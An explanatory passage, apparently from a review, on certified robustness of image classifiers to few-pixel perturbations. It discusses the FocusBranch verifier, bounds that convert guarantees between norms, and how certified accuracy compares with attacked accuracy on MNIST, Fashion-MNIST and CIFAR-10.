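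For example, an image has four pixels, the budget is two, and a linear bound starts at 8. Changing the pixels can lower the bound by at most 5, 4, 1 and 1 respectively. Changing the first two could lower it to −1, so the bound does not yet prove robustness. But if the third pixel must be one of the two, the lowest possible value is 8 − 1 − 5 = 2, which rules out every pair containing it. The same holds for the fourth pixel, so only the pair made up of the first two remains. In a real network, fixing which pixels change also tightens the linear bound, which may rule out that pair too. If not, an exact solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

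On a 28-by-28 image with a budget of five, one successful bound for two fixed pixels rules out about 79 million sets of five.

FocusBranch can also require that a certain number of changed pixels come from a larger group. To cover all six pairs from pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, for example, it can check just three groups, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, because each pair lies in at least one of them. Before it starts, the program samples groups of different sizes, estimates how often and how quickly it can prove them safe, and chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time.

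Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using four H100 GPUs, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They skipped images for which an attack had already found an adversarial example. The table shows how many of the remaining images they verified and the average time per verified image.

| Network | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
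|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 384 neurons | 89 of 89, under 0.1 s | 85 of 85, 0.5 s | 70 of 73, 5 s | 49 of 61, 54 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 84 of 84, 9 s | 74 of 74, 20 s | 67 of 67, 49 s | 55 of 62, 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 neurons | 68 of 68, 17 s | 54 of 60, 135 s | 32 of 54, 305 s | 4 of 47, 602 s |

The average times exclude failed runs, so they understate how long the harder settings take. The largest network, with 34,688 neurons, was tested only on ten images with three-pixel perturbations. FocusBranch verified eight of the nine candidates within a one-hour limit, taking 793 seconds on average.

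For five-pixel perturbations, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 candidates across 11 networks, compared with 375 for CoVerD+top-t-GP, the strongest earlier verifier in the comparison. Much of that gain may come from faster execution, since FocusBranch can bound many groups of pixels in one batch and the earlier tool cannot. On one network, the earlier verifier verified 31 of 70 images and FocusBranch verified 61. FocusBranch still verified 56 when restricted to essentially the same way of splitting as the earlier verifier.

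### Converting guarantees between norms

Most certificates are for L2 or L-infinity perturbations, and they cover a sparse change only if the whole change fits inside the certified ball. Changing k colour pixels from black to white has an L1 norm of 3k, an L2 norm of √(3k) and an L-infinity norm of 1. The table shows what guarantees at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets would imply for such changes.

| Guarantee | Implied L1 radius | Colour pixels covered |
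|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.03 | 0 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| L1, 12 | 12 | 4 |

The zeros don't depend on the pixels being black or white. Even a mid-grey pixel can move by 0.5 in each channel, a change with an L2 norm of 0.87.

Jia and colleagues measured how much this conversion loses. They took an L2 certificate based on Gaussian noise, chose the best noise level for each pixel budget, and converted the result. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at one changed pixel was 11.8%, compared with 70.4% for Levine and Feizi's method. At five pixels the figures were 0.0% and 61.0%.

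Guarantees under L1 and L-infinity together are worth more than either alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, work out what they imply for every norm in between. For L2, a short argument gives the main result when the classifier is linear. Let w be the gradient of the margin and M the margin itself. A guarantee of radius ε₁ in L1 means that ε₁·max|wᵢ| is at most M, and a guarantee of radius ε∞ in L-infinity means that ε∞·Σ|wᵢ| is at most M. Since ‖w‖₂² can't exceed max|wᵢ| times Σ|wᵢ|, it is at most M²/(ε₁ε∞). The L2 distance to the boundary, M/‖w‖₂, is therefore at least

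√(ε₁ε∞).

For a linear classifier, guarantees at Croce and Hein's MNIST radii of 1 in L1 and 0.1 in L-infinity imply an L2 radius of 0.316. If the classifier isn't linear, they imply only about 0.105, barely more than the L-infinity guarantee gives by itself. The stronger result also applies to ReLU networks, which are linear within separate regions of the input space, as long as the region around the image is large enough. Croce and Hein therefore train networks with a penalty that pushes the decision boundary and the edges of these regions away from the training images in both L1 and L-infinity.

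On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 2/255 in L-infinity, the resulting network had a certified accuracy of 35.4% against all three kinds of perturbation. Its accuracy under attack was 36.2%, so the certified figure is less than one point below the true robust accuracy. Networks trained for provable robustness under L2 or L-infinity alone had a certified accuracy of at most 2.0% on the same test. However, the new network's clean accuracy was only 53.0%. A network adversarially trained on all three norms had a higher accuracy under attack, 42.9%, but a certified accuracy of 0%.

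The result covers Lp norms with p ≥ 1, so it doesn't include L0. Any protection against whole-pixel changes comes from the L1 guarantee. An L1 radius of 1 on MNIST covers any change to one greyscale pixel, but a radius of 2 on CIFAR-10 doesn't cover changing one colour pixel from black to white.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

The FocusBranch results include both figures for the same network, images and pixel budget, so they provide matched pairs for sparse changes. Eleven networks, nine for MNIST and two for Fashion-MNIST, have results at all four budgets on 100 images each. The totals below combine these networks, so each is out of 1,100.

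| Pixels changed | Unbroken by attack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 0 points |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 1 point |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 9 points |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 25 points |

With a budget of three pixels, the attack and the proofs give the same result for every image, so the robust accuracy of these networks on these images is exactly 85.5%. The attack, σ-zero, counts changed entries, which are the same as pixels in greyscale images. The gap between the attack and the proofs at larger budgets comes mainly from the time limit, because FocusBranch would determine whether each image can be attacked within the budget if its solver had unlimited time.

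Training can narrow the gap between the number of images an attack fails to break and the number certified as robust, without making the network noticeably harder to attack. Deng and colleagues retrained one MNIST network with a method designed to make L0 proofs easier. With a budget of five pixels, the σ-zero attack failed on 68 images for the original network and 70 for the retrained one, while the number of certified images rose from 47 to 61.

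For randomised ablation, the closest comparison between certificates and attacks is on MNIST with 45 pixels kept. The median certificate was eight pixels, and the median successful attack changed 31. The same attack needed nine pixels on an ordinary network and four on one trained against L-infinity perturbations. The two medians aren't from quite the same data, since the attack ran on only 275 test images. Better estimates of the votes could narrow the gap only slightly, because a certificate based only on vote shares can't exceed 11 pixels for this classifier. The attack may also have been far from optimal, because each query required 10,000 classifications.

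There is much less evidence for colour images. FocusBranch has results for only one CIFAR-10 network, tested on ten images with a budget of three pixels. Five of the images were unbroken and four were certified. Neither Levine and Feizi nor Deng and colleagues test the robust CIFAR-10 models that sparse attacks break at 20 pixels, so they give no matched pair for those models. Randomised ablation would also work poorly at 20 pixels, because each copy could keep at most 34 of the 1,024 pixels. With 25 kept, clean accuracy was 68.4% and the median certificate was six pixels.
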